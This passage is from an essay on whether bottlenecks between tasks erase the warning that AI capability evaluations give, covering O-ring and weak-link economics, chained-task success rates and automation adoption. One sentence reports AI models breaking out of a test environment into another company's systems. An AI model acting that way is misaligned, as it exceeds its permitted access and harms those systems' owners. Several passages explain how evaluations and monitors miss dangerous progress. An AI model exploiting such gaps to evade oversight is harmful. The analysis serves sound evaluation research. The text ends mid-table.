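# Do bottlenecks between tasks erase the warning that AI capability evaluations give?

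## What would it mean for an evaluation to give warning?

Governments and AI companies test AI systems for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. They expect the tests to reveal a danger in time to prepare for it. One reason to doubt this is that many jobs consist of steps that must all succeed. An AI system that can do nine of the ten steps in settling an insurance claim changes little for the insurer, which still needs a clerk for every claim, but a system that can do all ten may let the insurer do without clerks. Harmful projects have steps too. If AI can do nine tenths of an attack and few people can do the rest, test scores may rise for years while AI causes little harm, until one more improvement lets anyone who can use the system carry out the whole attack.

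How sudden such a change is doesn't determine how early someone could have seen it coming. We need a few terms to keep the two separate.

### Parts and wholes

Tasks are complementary when doing one of them better raises the value of doing the others well, so that none can fully make up for another. Cooking and serving in a restaurant are like this: good food is worth more if it reaches the table hot, and no amount of skill in the kitchen makes up for a waiter who never comes. The bottleneck is the task that currently limits the whole result, whatever happens to the other tasks. At an airport with a single open passport desk, faster baggage handling gets nobody out of the building sooner. Open five more desks and the bottleneck may move to the baggage belt. (Economists formalise this either by multiplying the qualities of all tasks together, in the O-ring model, or by letting the scarcest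 task hold down total output, in weak-link models.)

A component test measures one skill or step on its own, as when a driving examiner asks a learner to park. An end-to-end test counts success only when the whole job is complete, as when the learner has to reach an address across town. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes both kinds of test for hacking. Its component tests are "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Its end-to-end test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it.

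The number of steps a model completes and its chance of finishing the whole chain can improve by very different amounts. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, a solid but not dramatic improvement over the 16 completed by the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But Mythos Preview finished the entire chain in three of its ten attempts, and no earlier model had ever finished it.

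In biology, AI models have helped novices with one part of a task without measurably helping them complete the whole. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), by Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites a study in which non-experts tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those with an advanced AI model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol, compared with those who had only the internet. Yet a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work. A trial of that size could miss a modest effect. Still, anyone who read only the protocol study would have overestimated how much the models helped novices.

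A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help with, something that could cause severe harm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the aim as finding out whether a system is approaching or has passed a threshold that makes severe harm possible. Testers use proxy tasks, which they hope will give strong evidence of how the system would perform on the real ones. It matters a great deal whether such an evaluation is a component test or an end-to-end test.

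The missing step also depends on the actor. In CSIS's account, every actor starts with some of what it needs to cause a harm (money, expertise, materials, access), AI adds more, and the harm becomes feasible once the actor has enough. The same model might supply the last thing a well-equipped laboratory needs and still leave a novice far short. There may therefore be no single "tenth step" to watch for, so CSIS wants evaluators to name the actor, the outcome and the bottleneck that the model removes or weakens.

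### Where the expectation of warning came from

The idea that such tests could give warning owes much to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), written by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. It proposed that before a large training run, developers should examine weaker models for "early warning signs" and try to forecast what the larger model would be able to do. Researchers could then repeat the tests at regular intervals during the run. The paper said the tests should cover a wide range of difficulty, so that researchers could follow progress toward a danger threshold. Shevlane's post about the work for the general public was titled *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (2023).

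Shevlane and colleagues wrote that the riskiest cases would involve several dangerous capabilities together, and that users, hired helpers or other AI systems might supply some of them. They also listed ways in which evaluations could fail as a warning. Some capabilities emerge only at larger scale, which makes forecasts from small models much harder, and developers might trust the results too much and release a risky model.

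Researchers were slower to ask how long before the danger an evaluation should give warning. In a post, Google DeepMind (2024) described methods for assessing how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails, as possible parts of a future early warning system. In a talk from about the same time, *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind said the company wanted its evaluations to trigger some time before a capability became exploitable, but that there was very little work on measuring this "time to trigger". One approach she described was to split a task into subtasks and predict success on the whole task from success on the subtasks, though this prediction is the hard step if bottlenecks are what matter.

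*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) judged that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Passing a test is therefore stronger evidence than failing one. If a model passes a hacking test, it can hack, at least under the test's conditions, but a model that fails may only have had poor tools or too little time.

### Warning time and response time

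Warning time is the interval between a test result that decision makers could act on and the moment the effect becomes possible. Response time is how long they need to put a safeguard, rule or defence in place after a warning. Hacking is the best-documented example of how the two relate, because four events in that field have exact or approximate dates.

- April 2025: an AI system passes a component test. Before this month no model could complete the AI Security Institute's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks.
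- April 2026: the whole chain works in a test. Mythos Preview finishes "The Last Ones".
- 16 November 2026: the first real use becomes public. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes an operation that, as Otto (2026) reported in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, Google's analysts believe to be the first attack that AI ran from end to end with no human involved at any stage.
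- No date yet: use becomes widespread. The database *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 reported attacks with stated or suspected AI use up to 17 November 2026, and in 25 of them the AI ran the attack on its own.

The component result came about nineteen months before Google's announcement, and the full chain came about seven months before it.

These intervals are less precise than they look. Google's date is the date of a report, and the attack came earlier. Another event could also count as the first real use. In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that models undergoing a test had broken out of their test environment and into another company's systems, which nobody had intended (O'Brien 2026, *Unprecedented*). One day after Google announced a "first", a database held 25 cases of AI acting on its own, so it almost certainly applies a looser standard of autonomy than Google did.

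Attackers were already using AI to carry out parts of attacks before any model completed the institute's chain. *AI Hacking Incidents* classes AI as having done some of the attack work itself in none of 27 reported attacks in 2024, 13 of 80 in 2025 and 79 of 177 in 2026 so far. The counts cover only published reports, so some of the rise may reflect closer attention. Large-scale use came later, if it has happened at all. At the end of April 2026 Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, said that fully agentic, mass-scale attacks had not yet been widely observed, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*.

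When warning time ends depends on the effect in question. For a criminal group, an unattended attack becomes possible on the day the group obtains a good enough system. That day was before 16 November 2026, but outsiders cannot date it more precisely. The April 2026 result could therefore have given at most seven months' warning of the attack Google described. Waiting for widespread use would give no warning of such an attack. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues on similar grounds that safety and security policy should respond mainly to demonstrated capability rather than to wide deployment, though it grants that real-world barriers affect how much a new capability helps an attacker.

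A warning is useful only if warning time exceeds response time. Suppose a hospital group needs twelve months to replace its old, unprotected machines. If it had started in April 2025, in response to the component result, it would have finished in April 2026, when the first model completed the full chain. If it had waited for the full chain, it would finish in April 2027, five months after Google's report. The seven months between the full chain and Google's report would be ample for an organisation that can update its software in a week.

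Component results are early but weak signals, so not everyone should act on them. In April 2025 a hospital manager knew that some model could solve some isolated puzzles, but many isolated skills never combine into a broader capability. The definition of warning time requires a result on which decision makers *could act*, and for a costly measure they may have to wait for stronger evidence and accept a shorter interval.

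*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides a response into detecting the problem, understanding it, deciding what to do and intervening. It points out that late detection can prevent an otherwise effective measure from being used. The stages can overlap, though. Automatic limits can act before anyone understands the problem, and some safeguards work without detecting a specific danger. Preparing such measures in advance shortens the response time, which is often easier than getting an earlier warning.

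Detection tends to run late for a reason that Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) set out in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. In their model a system has a true level of danger, *y*, which rises over time, and evaluators know only the highest level that some test has demonstrated. What they have is a lower bound. Let *y\** be the threshold they care about, and let *r* be the sensitivity of the tests, meaning the rate at which they detect danger per unit of *y*. If *r* is constant, the chance that the tests have revealed the crossing is

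1 − exp(−*r*(*y* − *y\**)).

When the system crosses the threshold, *y* equals *y\** and the chance is zero. By the time it has moved 1/*r* past the threshold, the chance has risen to about 63%. More sensitive tests shorten the lag, but on this model an alarm set exactly at the danger level always sounds late. Evaluators have to set it lower to get any warning time. The safety buffers in company safety frameworks follow this reasoning. They are margins below a danger threshold that should leave time to prepare.

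### Three separate claims

The worry about the tenth step combines three claims: that progress in the parts is steady, that the effect on the whole is abrupt, and that the abruptness removes the warning. Whether one claim is true doesn't determine whether the next is.

People who follow AI cyber capabilities disagree about whether the parts improve steadily. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the institute left open whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, holds in its testimony *The AI Security Landscape* (2026) that today's cyber capabilities follow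 a long-standing trend and are not an unexpected jump.

Steady progress on individual tasks has an abrupt overall effect only if the tasks are complementary, the last bottleneck is removed quickly, and people start using the finished capability soon after it exists. If half of all firms, or half of all attackers, take five years to adopt a system that can do all ten steps, the effect is spread over years even if the capability arrived in a day.

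Even a very abrupt effect can come with warning. Suppose crews build a bridge inward from both banks of a river over three years. No cars cross until opening day, and thousands cross every day from then on. The ferry operator downstream loses most of the business overnight, but has had three years' notice. The operator's warning depends on what they could see and work out beforehand and on how long it takes to sell a ferry, rather than on how suddenly the traffic changed.

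An abrupt effect leads to a loss of warning only when combined with another problem. A government may miss gradual progress because it runs end-to-end tests and records only success or failure, ignoring how many steps the model completed. Or it may see the remaining gap but not know how fast it is closing. The AI Security Institute acknowledges a similar limit when it writes that its evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold. The gap may also close in a way that nobody was monitoring. For example, Shevlane and colleagues observe that users or hired helpers can supply a capability the model lacks, and a test of the model alone would not detect this. Finally, a government may forecast the date correctly but need more time to respond than it has left.

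Any one of these would be enough, but each is a claim about tests, forecasts or institutions and needs its own evidence, which the complementarity of the tasks does not provide.

A gradual effect does not guarantee warning either. For example, a slow leak inside a wall can do damage for months before the plaster comes down and the owner finds out.

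## Why can total output stall while every part improves?

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components. It exploded in 1986 because NASA launched it at a temperature at which the O-rings, rubber seals between sections of a booster rocket, failed. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modeled production of this kind, in which a mistake in any task can ruin the whole product. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, later built a more flexible weak-link model. In both models, the parts of a job can improve for years while total output barely rises. The stall has a different cause in each, and neither model by itself makes the eventual rise abrupt.

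### Multiplying the quality of every task

Kremer imagines a firm that carries out *n* tasks, with one worker on each. The quality of the worker at task *i* is *qᵢ*, the share of the product's full value that survives, on average, once that worker has finished. A *q* of 0.95 may describe someone who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and wrecks the product otherwise, or someone who always takes 5% off its value. Expected output is

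E(*y*) = *k*^α × (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *qₙ*) × *n* × *B*.

Here *y* is output and E(*y*) is its average over many attempts. The firm's capital, such as machines and buildings, is *k*, and the exponent α lies between 0 and 1, so doubling capital less than doubles output. *B* is what each worker would produce with one unit of capital if everyone worked perfectly. Only the bracketed product of qualities matters for bottlenecks. The qualities multiply because Kremer assumes that workers make mistakes independently.

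The tasks are complementary because their qualities multiply. If nine of ten tasks have a quality of 0.7, raising the tenth from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the product by 0.016. If the nine have a quality of 0.99, the same improvement increases it by 0.37, about 23 times as much. Quantity can't make up for quality within a single chain. In Kremer's example, a restaurant can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones.

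The product can also stay close to zero while every part improves. With 32 tasks, raising each quality from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the product about 47,000-fold, from about two in ten billion to about one in a hundred thousand, which is still too small for customers to notice.

### Leaning towards the scarcest task

Quality has a ceiling, since nobody can do a task better than perfectly. Quantity has none, and much of what machines bring is quantity. Jones (2010), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, therefore used a function with a constant elasticity of substitution. For a finite list of tasks we can write it as

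*Y* = (*a*₁*Y*₁^η + *a*₂*Y*₂^η + … + *aₙYₙ*^η)^(1/η).

*Y* is total output, *Yᵢ* is the amount of task *i* that gets done, and *aᵢ* is a weight for the task's importance. The weights sum to one. η (eta) determines how easily tasks can substitute for one another. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − η). If one task becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, firms cut their relative use of it by σ%. In a weak-link model, η is negative and σ is below one, so every task is essential and total output stays finite even if some tasks are done in unlimited amounts.

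The function is a kind of average. Suppose half the tasks, by weight, are at level 1 and the other half are at level 4. When η = 1, the result is the ordinary average, 2.5. The result falls to 2 as η approaches 0, to 1.6 at η = −1, and towards 1, the level of the weakest tasks, as η goes to minus infinity.

Jones treats Kremer's model as the extreme case in which inputs can't replace one another at all. That is right about quantities, because every unit of the product needs every task. But higher quality in one task can partly make up for lower quality in another. For example, a slightly better cook can offset a slightly worse waiter, but not an absent one.

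The number of tasks affects output in Kremer's model but not in the weak-link model. If every task is at 0.9, Kremer's product is 0.034 with 32 tasks and practically zero with 320, while the weak-link average is 0.9 in both cases. Weak-link output also doubles if every task doubles, so it stalls only when some tasks lag behind.

How much would output rise if machines became infinitely productive at some of the tasks? Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive the answer for any elasticity, but σ = 0.5 is the easiest case to follow. Then η = −1, and the function turns into

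1/*Y* = *a*₁/*Y*₁ + *a*₂/*Y*₂ + … + *aₙ*/*Yₙ*.

In a competitive market, each term's share of the total on the right equals that task's share of all income. So if the tasks in question earn a share *s* of income, their terms add up to *s*/*Y* and the remaining terms to (1 − *s*)/*Y*. Now let machines do those tasks in unlimited amounts while everything else stays the same. Their terms shrink to zero, which leaves 1/*Y*′ = (1 − *s*)/*Y* for the new output *Y*′. Hence

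*Y*′/*Y* = 1/(1 − *s*).

Travel time follows the same rule. If a ten-hour journey is made up of nine hours of flying and one hour of queuing, even an instantaneous flight would make the journey only ten times as fast, because the hour of queuing would remain.

For other elasticities below one, output grows by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*)) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). The table lists this factor.

| Share *s* made infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
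|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Most of the gain in output comes when the last tasks are improved. At σ = 0.5, perfecting the first 90% of the economy adds nine times the original output, and perfecting the next nine percentage points adds ninety times. Until then, further improvement at the same tasks soon adds little. If machines become ten times as productive at tasks that earn half of all income, output rises by 82%. If they then become another million times more productive at those tasks, output rises by only another 10%.

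Jones and Tonetti, who also use weak links to simulate future growth, choose σ = 0.3. At that value, making software, which accounts for about 2% of US output, infinitely productive would raise output by less than 1%. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which they put at a third of output, would raise it by less than a fifth. These results depend heavily on σ. At σ = 0.75, the same change to cognitive work would more than triple output.

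Their evidence for a low value is indirect. Estimates of how easily capital replaces labour mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and in their model such estimates are an upper limit on σ. They also point to computers' share of income. When σ is below one, the price of a task that becomes abundant falls faster than its quantity grows, so its share of income falls. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, according to Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Yet computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to about 3%. This is good evidence about computers as firms have used them so far, but weaker evidence about machines that could also take over the tasks around the computer.

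The formula also takes the list of required tasks as fixed. Jones and Tonetti treat a new way of working as a new procedure for an old task, such as tilling soil with a tractor instead of an ox. But firms sometimes drop a task altogether. A shop that moves online no longer needs anyone at the till, so that bottleneck disappears without the cashier's job being automated. The formula doesn't determine how soon *s* will grow, either. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts much faster growth than Jones does, partly because its author expects automation to come earlier.

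### A chain of 32 steps

Kremer's multiplication is the better guide for a job that either works or fails, such as the AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Suppose each step independently succeeds with the same probability *p*, and one failure ends the attempt. The attack then succeeds with probability *p*³². Each step must succeed about 86.6% of the time for a 1% chance of finishing, about 97.9% for a 50% chance, and about 99.7% for a 90% chance.

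Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to ask how long a chain a model can complete. If the required chance of success is *P*, the answer is

*H* = ln(*P*) / ln(*p*).

A model that succeeds at each step 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693, so an improvement of less than one percentage point makes the chain ten times as long.

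How suddenly the whole chain starts to work depends on how *p* changes over time. There is some basis for assuming that the failure rate halves every four months. METR, a research organisation, measures the time horizon of AI models, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that METR's early results fit a constant chance of failure for each minute of human work. On that account, a task succeeds only if all its subtasks do, and halving the failure rate doubles the time horizon. The January 2026 post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* gives a doubling time for the horizon of 131 days since 2023, a little over four months. Later fits to such data have cast doubt on the constant failure rate, so the four-month figure is best taken as a round number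 for a worked example.

The table starts at a point where each step fails 32% of the time.

| Month | One step succeeds | 32-step chain succeeds | 320-step chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 4 | 84% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |
| 8 | 92% | 7% | under 0.1% |
| 12 | 96% | 27% | under 0.1% |
| 16 | 98% | 52% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 99% | 72% | 4% |
| 24 | 99.5% | 85% | 20% |
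| 28 | 99.75% | 92% | 45% |
| 32 | 99.9% | 96% | 67% |

The 32-step chain's chance of success rises from 1% to 50% in about 11 months, and from 10% to 90% in about 18 months. That is fast for an institution that needs two years to change a rule, but it is still a gradual rise.

Under this kind of progress, a longer chain's success rate rises later but no more suddenly. The 320-step chain also needs about 11 months to go from 1% to 50% and about 18 months from 10% to 90%, but it starts about 13 months later. This is because, when failures are rare, a chain of *n* steps with failure rate *f* succeeds with a probability of about e^(−*nf*), so only the product *nf* matters. Doubling the number of steps has the same effect as doubling the failure rate, so it delays the chain by the four months the failure rate takes to halve. Making the chain ten times as long delays it by a little more than three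 halvings, and its curve keeps the same shape.

Suppose instead that the success rate of each step rises by one percentage point a month. The 32-step chain again takes about 11 months to go from 1% to 50%. The 320-step chain takes about 1.2 months, because it goes from 1% to 50% as the success rate per step rises from 98.6% to 99.8%. The longer chain has the same 320 complementary steps under both kinds of progress, but its rise takes nine times as long under one as under the other, so complementarity alone doesn't make the change abrupt.

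Steady gains of one point a month are hard to believe close to the ceiling. Going from 99% to 100% would mean eliminating every remaining kind of failure in the time it took to go from 60% to 61%. A similar jump could happen once, though, if most of the remaining failures share a cause, such as a model losing track of its files, because a single fix could then remove them at all 320 steps.

### What an observer sees on the way

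Scores on component tests can rise long before a whole chain of tasks works, and a record of only completed jobs, or completed attacks, stays flat in the meantime. If a hundred attempts take place each month, the 32-step chain in the table typically produces no successes in any month up to month 4, about seven in month 8, and about fifty in month 16. Over the first eight months, a component test shows the success rate of a single step rising from 68% to 92%, three quarters of the way to 100%.

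A pass-or-fail test of the whole chain has the same weakness, because it ignores how far each run got. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of more than 1,500 papers on AI agents, concludes that signals based only on the outcome become less informative as tasks get longer. Researchers have responded by scoring the intermediate steps.

Component scores can also hide progress, but at a later stage. Between months 16 and 28, the success rate of a single step rises from 98% to 99.75%. On a 200-question test, this reduces the number of wrong answers from four to perhaps one or none. Over the same year, the 320-step chain goes from almost never working to working nearly half the time. Sinha and colleagues call this an illusion of diminishing returns: progress appears to slow on short tests while the length of feasible tasks grows as fast as ever. Plotting the failure rate on a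 ratio scale, where each halving covers the same distance, removes the illusion, but measuring such low failure rates requires a much larger test. At a failure rate of 0.25%, it takes about 4,000 trials to see ten failures.

Even a clear component signal isn't enough to predict when AI will be able to do the whole job. If a single step succeeds 92% of the time and failures halve every four months, the 32-step chain will reach a 50% success rate in about eight months and the 320-step chain in about 21 months. An observer who doesn't know how many steps the real job has can't tell from the component score which timeline applies.

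Averaging over steps of unequal difficulty adds another error. Suppose 31 steps succeed 99.9% of the time and one step succeeds 5% of the time. The average success rate is 97%, and anyone who puts that average into the formula would expect the chain to work in more than a third of attempts. It actually works in about 5%, because the chain can do no better than its worst step. If an improved model raises that step to 99.9%, the chain's success rate jumps to about 97%, although the average for the steps rises by only three points. Reporting the weakest step's success rate alongside the average would show that the average overstates how well the chain works.

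The AI Security Institute's results suggest that some steps in its 32-step chain may be harder than others. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average but never finished the chain. If all the steps were equally hard and the first failure ended the run, a model with that average would finish in about a fifth of its attempts. A small number of attempts could explain why Claude Opus 4.6 never finished, but so could a few hard steps late in the chain.

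### Retries, repairs and mistakes that cluster

The 32-step calculation assumes that steps are independent, that nobody retries and that no human repairs a failure. Real work breaks all three assumptions, and correcting for them would raise the result in some cases and lower it in others.

Steps can become harder because they belong to a longer task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, ran four experiments in which two openly available reasoning models worked on the same problems at two lengths. Each time, doubling the number of steps requested lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were identical in both versions. The largest part of the effect appeared to come from the longer lists in the prompt. Multiplying scores from tests of isolated steps will therefore tend to overstate how well the whole chain of steps works.

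Sinha and colleagues also found that when models looked up numbers and kept a running total, planting more errors in the record of a model's earlier answers led it to make more new mistakes. This makes a model less likely to recover from an early mistake, but it changes nothing in tasks where the first mistake is fatal anyway. Models that reason at length before answering didn't show the effect.

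Failures may also cluster in particular jobs. Suppose half of all computer networks are easy targets, where each step of an attack succeeds 99% of the time, and half are hard, with 80% per step. The average step succeeds 89.5% of the time. If every step had that chance of success, independently of the others, a 32-step attack would succeed about 3% of the time. But because the failures cluster in the hard networks, the attack works on 36% of networks, nearly all of them easy ones. Such clustering makes the first successes come earlier and spreads the rise in the success rate over a longer period, because attacks on hard targets start to succeed later.

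Retrying failed steps makes the whole chain much more likely to succeed, provided that the system notices each failure and can undo it. At 86.6% per step, the 32-step chain succeeds 1% of the time. If each step gets one independent second attempt, the chain succeeds 56% of the time.

Voting can do even better. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave a separate AI agent each move of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player shifts a stack of disks between three pegs. For every move the system kept collecting answers until one led the others by *k* votes. In the worst case, where all wrong answers agree, the right answer wins with probability

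*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*).

With *k* = 3, the success rate of each step rises from 86.6% to 99.6%, and that of the 32-step chain rises from 1% to 89%. Meyerson and colleagues used fairly small models to complete more than a million steps without an error.

The puzzle suits the method unusually well because anyone can list its moves in advance, whereas someone breaking into an unfamiliar network has no such list. Voting also requires that no wrong answer be more likely than the right one. More votes can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time, and Meyerson and colleagues discarded suspicious-looking answers partly to reduce such shared errors. Still, the result shows how component tests can miss a change entirely. A better arrangement of the same model makes the whole chain work, while the success rate of a single answer stays the same. Chen and colleagues report the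 same pattern more generally, finding that a model completes measurably longer tasks when better software manages its tools, memory and retries.

Some users can also repeat the whole chain. Someone who needs only one success in a hundred independent attempts has even odds once each step works 85.6% of the time, whereas a single attempt requires 97.9%. If the failure rate per step halves every four months, they reach even odds 11 months earlier than with a single attempt. Their chance of at least one success also rises from 10% to 90% in about three months instead of 18. Easy retries can thus make a change both earlier and more abrupt, even though the underlying progress is the same.

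A hundred attempts help far less if they all fail at the same point. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs on the same task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Repeated attempts help even less against a target that can detect and block an attacker after the first few.

When people can repair failed steps, the benefit grows steadily from the beginning, with no long flat stretch. If each step succeeds 86.6% of the time and work continues after each failure, an average of 4.3 of the 32 steps go wrong. A competent person who can fix those steps can get the job done with a fraction of the human labour, although the AI system alone would finish only one time in a hundred. At 97.9% per step, about 0.7 steps per job need fixing, and at 99.7%, about 0.1. The number of repairs needed halves every four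 months. A firm that keeps skilled staff on hand could see the trend in its working hours more than a year before the system can reliably do the job unattended, while a user without those skills would see almost nothing until near the end.

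## Can smooth progress lead firms, and then the economy, to automate suddenly?

A machine that can do a task replaces workers only once a firm decides to use it. If tasks were independent, a firm could automate each one as soon as a machine was good enough, and smooth progress would lead to smooth adoption. When tasks are complementary, a firm may do better to wait for years and then automate several at once. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, derive this result from a version of Kremer's model in which the firm chooses which tasks to automate.

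### From no machines to two

Kremer gave each task its own worker. Gans and Goldfarb consider a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks and does each of them better with more time. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the details. The quality of a manual task is the worker's productivity *a* times the hours spent on it. For any task, the firm can instead rent a machine, which costs *r* and works at a fixed quality *q*. The worker then spreads the same total of *h* hours over the tasks that remain. If machines do *k* of the *n* tasks, output is

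*q*^*k* × (*ah*/(*n* − *k*))^(*n* − *k*).

A machine thus changes the quality of the task it performs and frees time for all the other tasks. Gans and Goldfarb call the second effect the "focus" mechanism.

Take a firm with three tasks, one worker, one unit of time and a productivity of one. Each machine costs 0.15. Without machines, the worker spends a third of the time on each task, so output is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27, or about 0.037. With one machine it is *q* × 1/2 × 1/2 = *q*/4, and with two it is *q*². The table shows what the firm has left after paying for the machines. The wage is the same in every row, so it doesn't affect how many machines the firm chooses.

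| Machines | Output | Left at *q* = 0.5 | Left at *q* = 0.6 | Left at *q* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/27 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| One | *q*/4 | −0.025 | 0.000 | 0.038 |
| Two | *q*² | −0.050 | 0.060 | 0.263 |

Using two machines is better than using none once *q* is above about 0.58, but using only one is better than none only when *q* is above about 0.75. The firm therefore never uses exactly one. As *q* increases from 0.57 to 0.59, output rises about ninefold and the worker stops doing two of the three tasks.

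The jump happens because the worker can move time freed by the machines to the remaining manual tasks. If the worker had to keep spending a third of their time on each manual task, then even with two machines that worked perfectly, output would be only 1/3. The machines would cost 0.30, leaving the firm with 0.033, less than it has without them.

Output jumps at the switching point but profit doesn't, because the extra output is worth 0.30, exactly the cost of the two machines. Only further improvement makes the firm better off. A firm that also has to retrain people or rewrite its procedures will wait until *q* is somewhat higher.

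Bundled adoption also depends on the price of machines. If a machine costs 0.01 instead of 0.15, the firm rents the first machine when *q* reaches 0.19 and the second when *q* reaches 0.29. In this example, the firm adopts the machines one at a time once the cost falls below about 0.065. Gans and Goldfarb therefore write that automation "can require bundled adoption". To predict whether it will, a forecaster would need to know the costs as well as the tasks.

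A count of the machines in use would stay at zero until the day the firm switches, but someone who measures *q* and knows the firm's costs could work out the switching point years ahead.

### One check for a whole chain

In many offices, unlike in Gans and Goldfarb's model, it matters which two tasks are automated, because each step uses the output of the one before and somebody has to check what the AI produces. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model work as an ordered sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or let AI do it and check the result. AI can also do several consecutive steps, with a person checking only the final output. Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. AI could do the three middle steps as one chain, and the data scientist would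 check only the report.

When AI does three steps in a chain, a person still needs to check the work only once, but the chain fails more often than a single step. Suppose each step takes a person ten minutes, a check takes nine minutes, the AI's own time doesn't count, and a failed run starts again from the beginning. If AI succeeds at each step with probability *p*, a chain of *L* steps takes an average of 9/*p*^*L* minutes of human time. Giving AI a single step saves time only if *p* is above 90%, but giving it all three as a chain saves time once *p* is above about 67%. As *p* rises from 66% to 68%, the fastest approach therefore switches from the person doing all three steps by hand to the AI doing all three and the person only checking.

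As in the three-task firm, the content of the work changes abruptly while the time saved grows gradually. The job takes 30 minutes by hand, just under 29 when *p* is 68%, and about 12 when *p* is 90%.

Automating a whole chain can also make it worthwhile to give AI a step that people do better. Suppose AI succeeds 95% of the time at the first and last steps but only 50% of the time at the middle one. On its own, the middle step takes a person 10 minutes, compared with 18 if AI tries and the person checks. But giving that step to the person breaks the chain and adds a second check, so the whole job takes about 29 minutes, compared with about 20 if AI does all three steps. With these numbers, firms would give AI the middle step once it succeeds about 34% of the time. Anyone who compared AI with people step by step would expect this to happen much later.

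Demirer and colleagues looked for signs of chaining in current AI use. They combined human ratings of what AI can do with data from Anthropic's Economic Index on the tasks it carries out. They took the order of the steps from business processes documented by practitioners and, for a wider range of occupations, from sequences generated by a language model. Steps done by AI were next to each other far more often than chance would produce. AI was also more likely to do similar steps in workflows where it did the neighbouring ones. It did a smaller share of the work when the steps suited to it were scattered through the workflow, even when the total share suited to it was the same.

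These patterns are good evidence that neighbouring steps affect each other. But they come from comparing workflows rather than tracking firms as AI improves, so the abrupt switch at a quality threshold remains a prediction.

Tasks can also be linked because what people learn from one helps them do the next. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) quotes an example from Philip Trammell. A programmer spends half the day writing code and half debugging it, and an AI system takes over the writing. If the programmer needs twice as long to debug code that someone else wrote, the AI saves no time. Once AI can debug as well, it frees the whole day. *Workflows and Automation* generalises the example. Automating the first few tasks in such a cluster does little or nothing for output, because workers keep doing them to make the other tasks easier. Automating the rest does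 much more.

### Why pay can rise until the last task goes

After the switch, the worker in the three-task firm gives one task their full attention, and total output depends on how well they do it. This can make the worker more valuable to the firm, and Gans and Goldfarb find that labour income can rise under partial automation. *O-Ring Automation*, a Marginal Revolution blog post on their paper, concludes that labour's share of income is "unlikely to collapse". That is reasonable as long as at least one essential task needs a person.

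In *Automation, Partial and Full*, Growiec (2021) examines what happens when no part of a task still needs people. The model splits a complex task into two complementary sub-tasks. Within each, machines can substitute for people wherever the technology allows. Under partial automation, only people can do the second sub-task, while under full automation, machines can do both.

For a numerical example, we set the elasticity between the sub-tasks at 0.5, weight them equally, and assume one machine does as much as one worker. The table shows output and the competitive wage per worker.

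| Machines per worker | Output, partial | Wage, partial | Output, full | Wage, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
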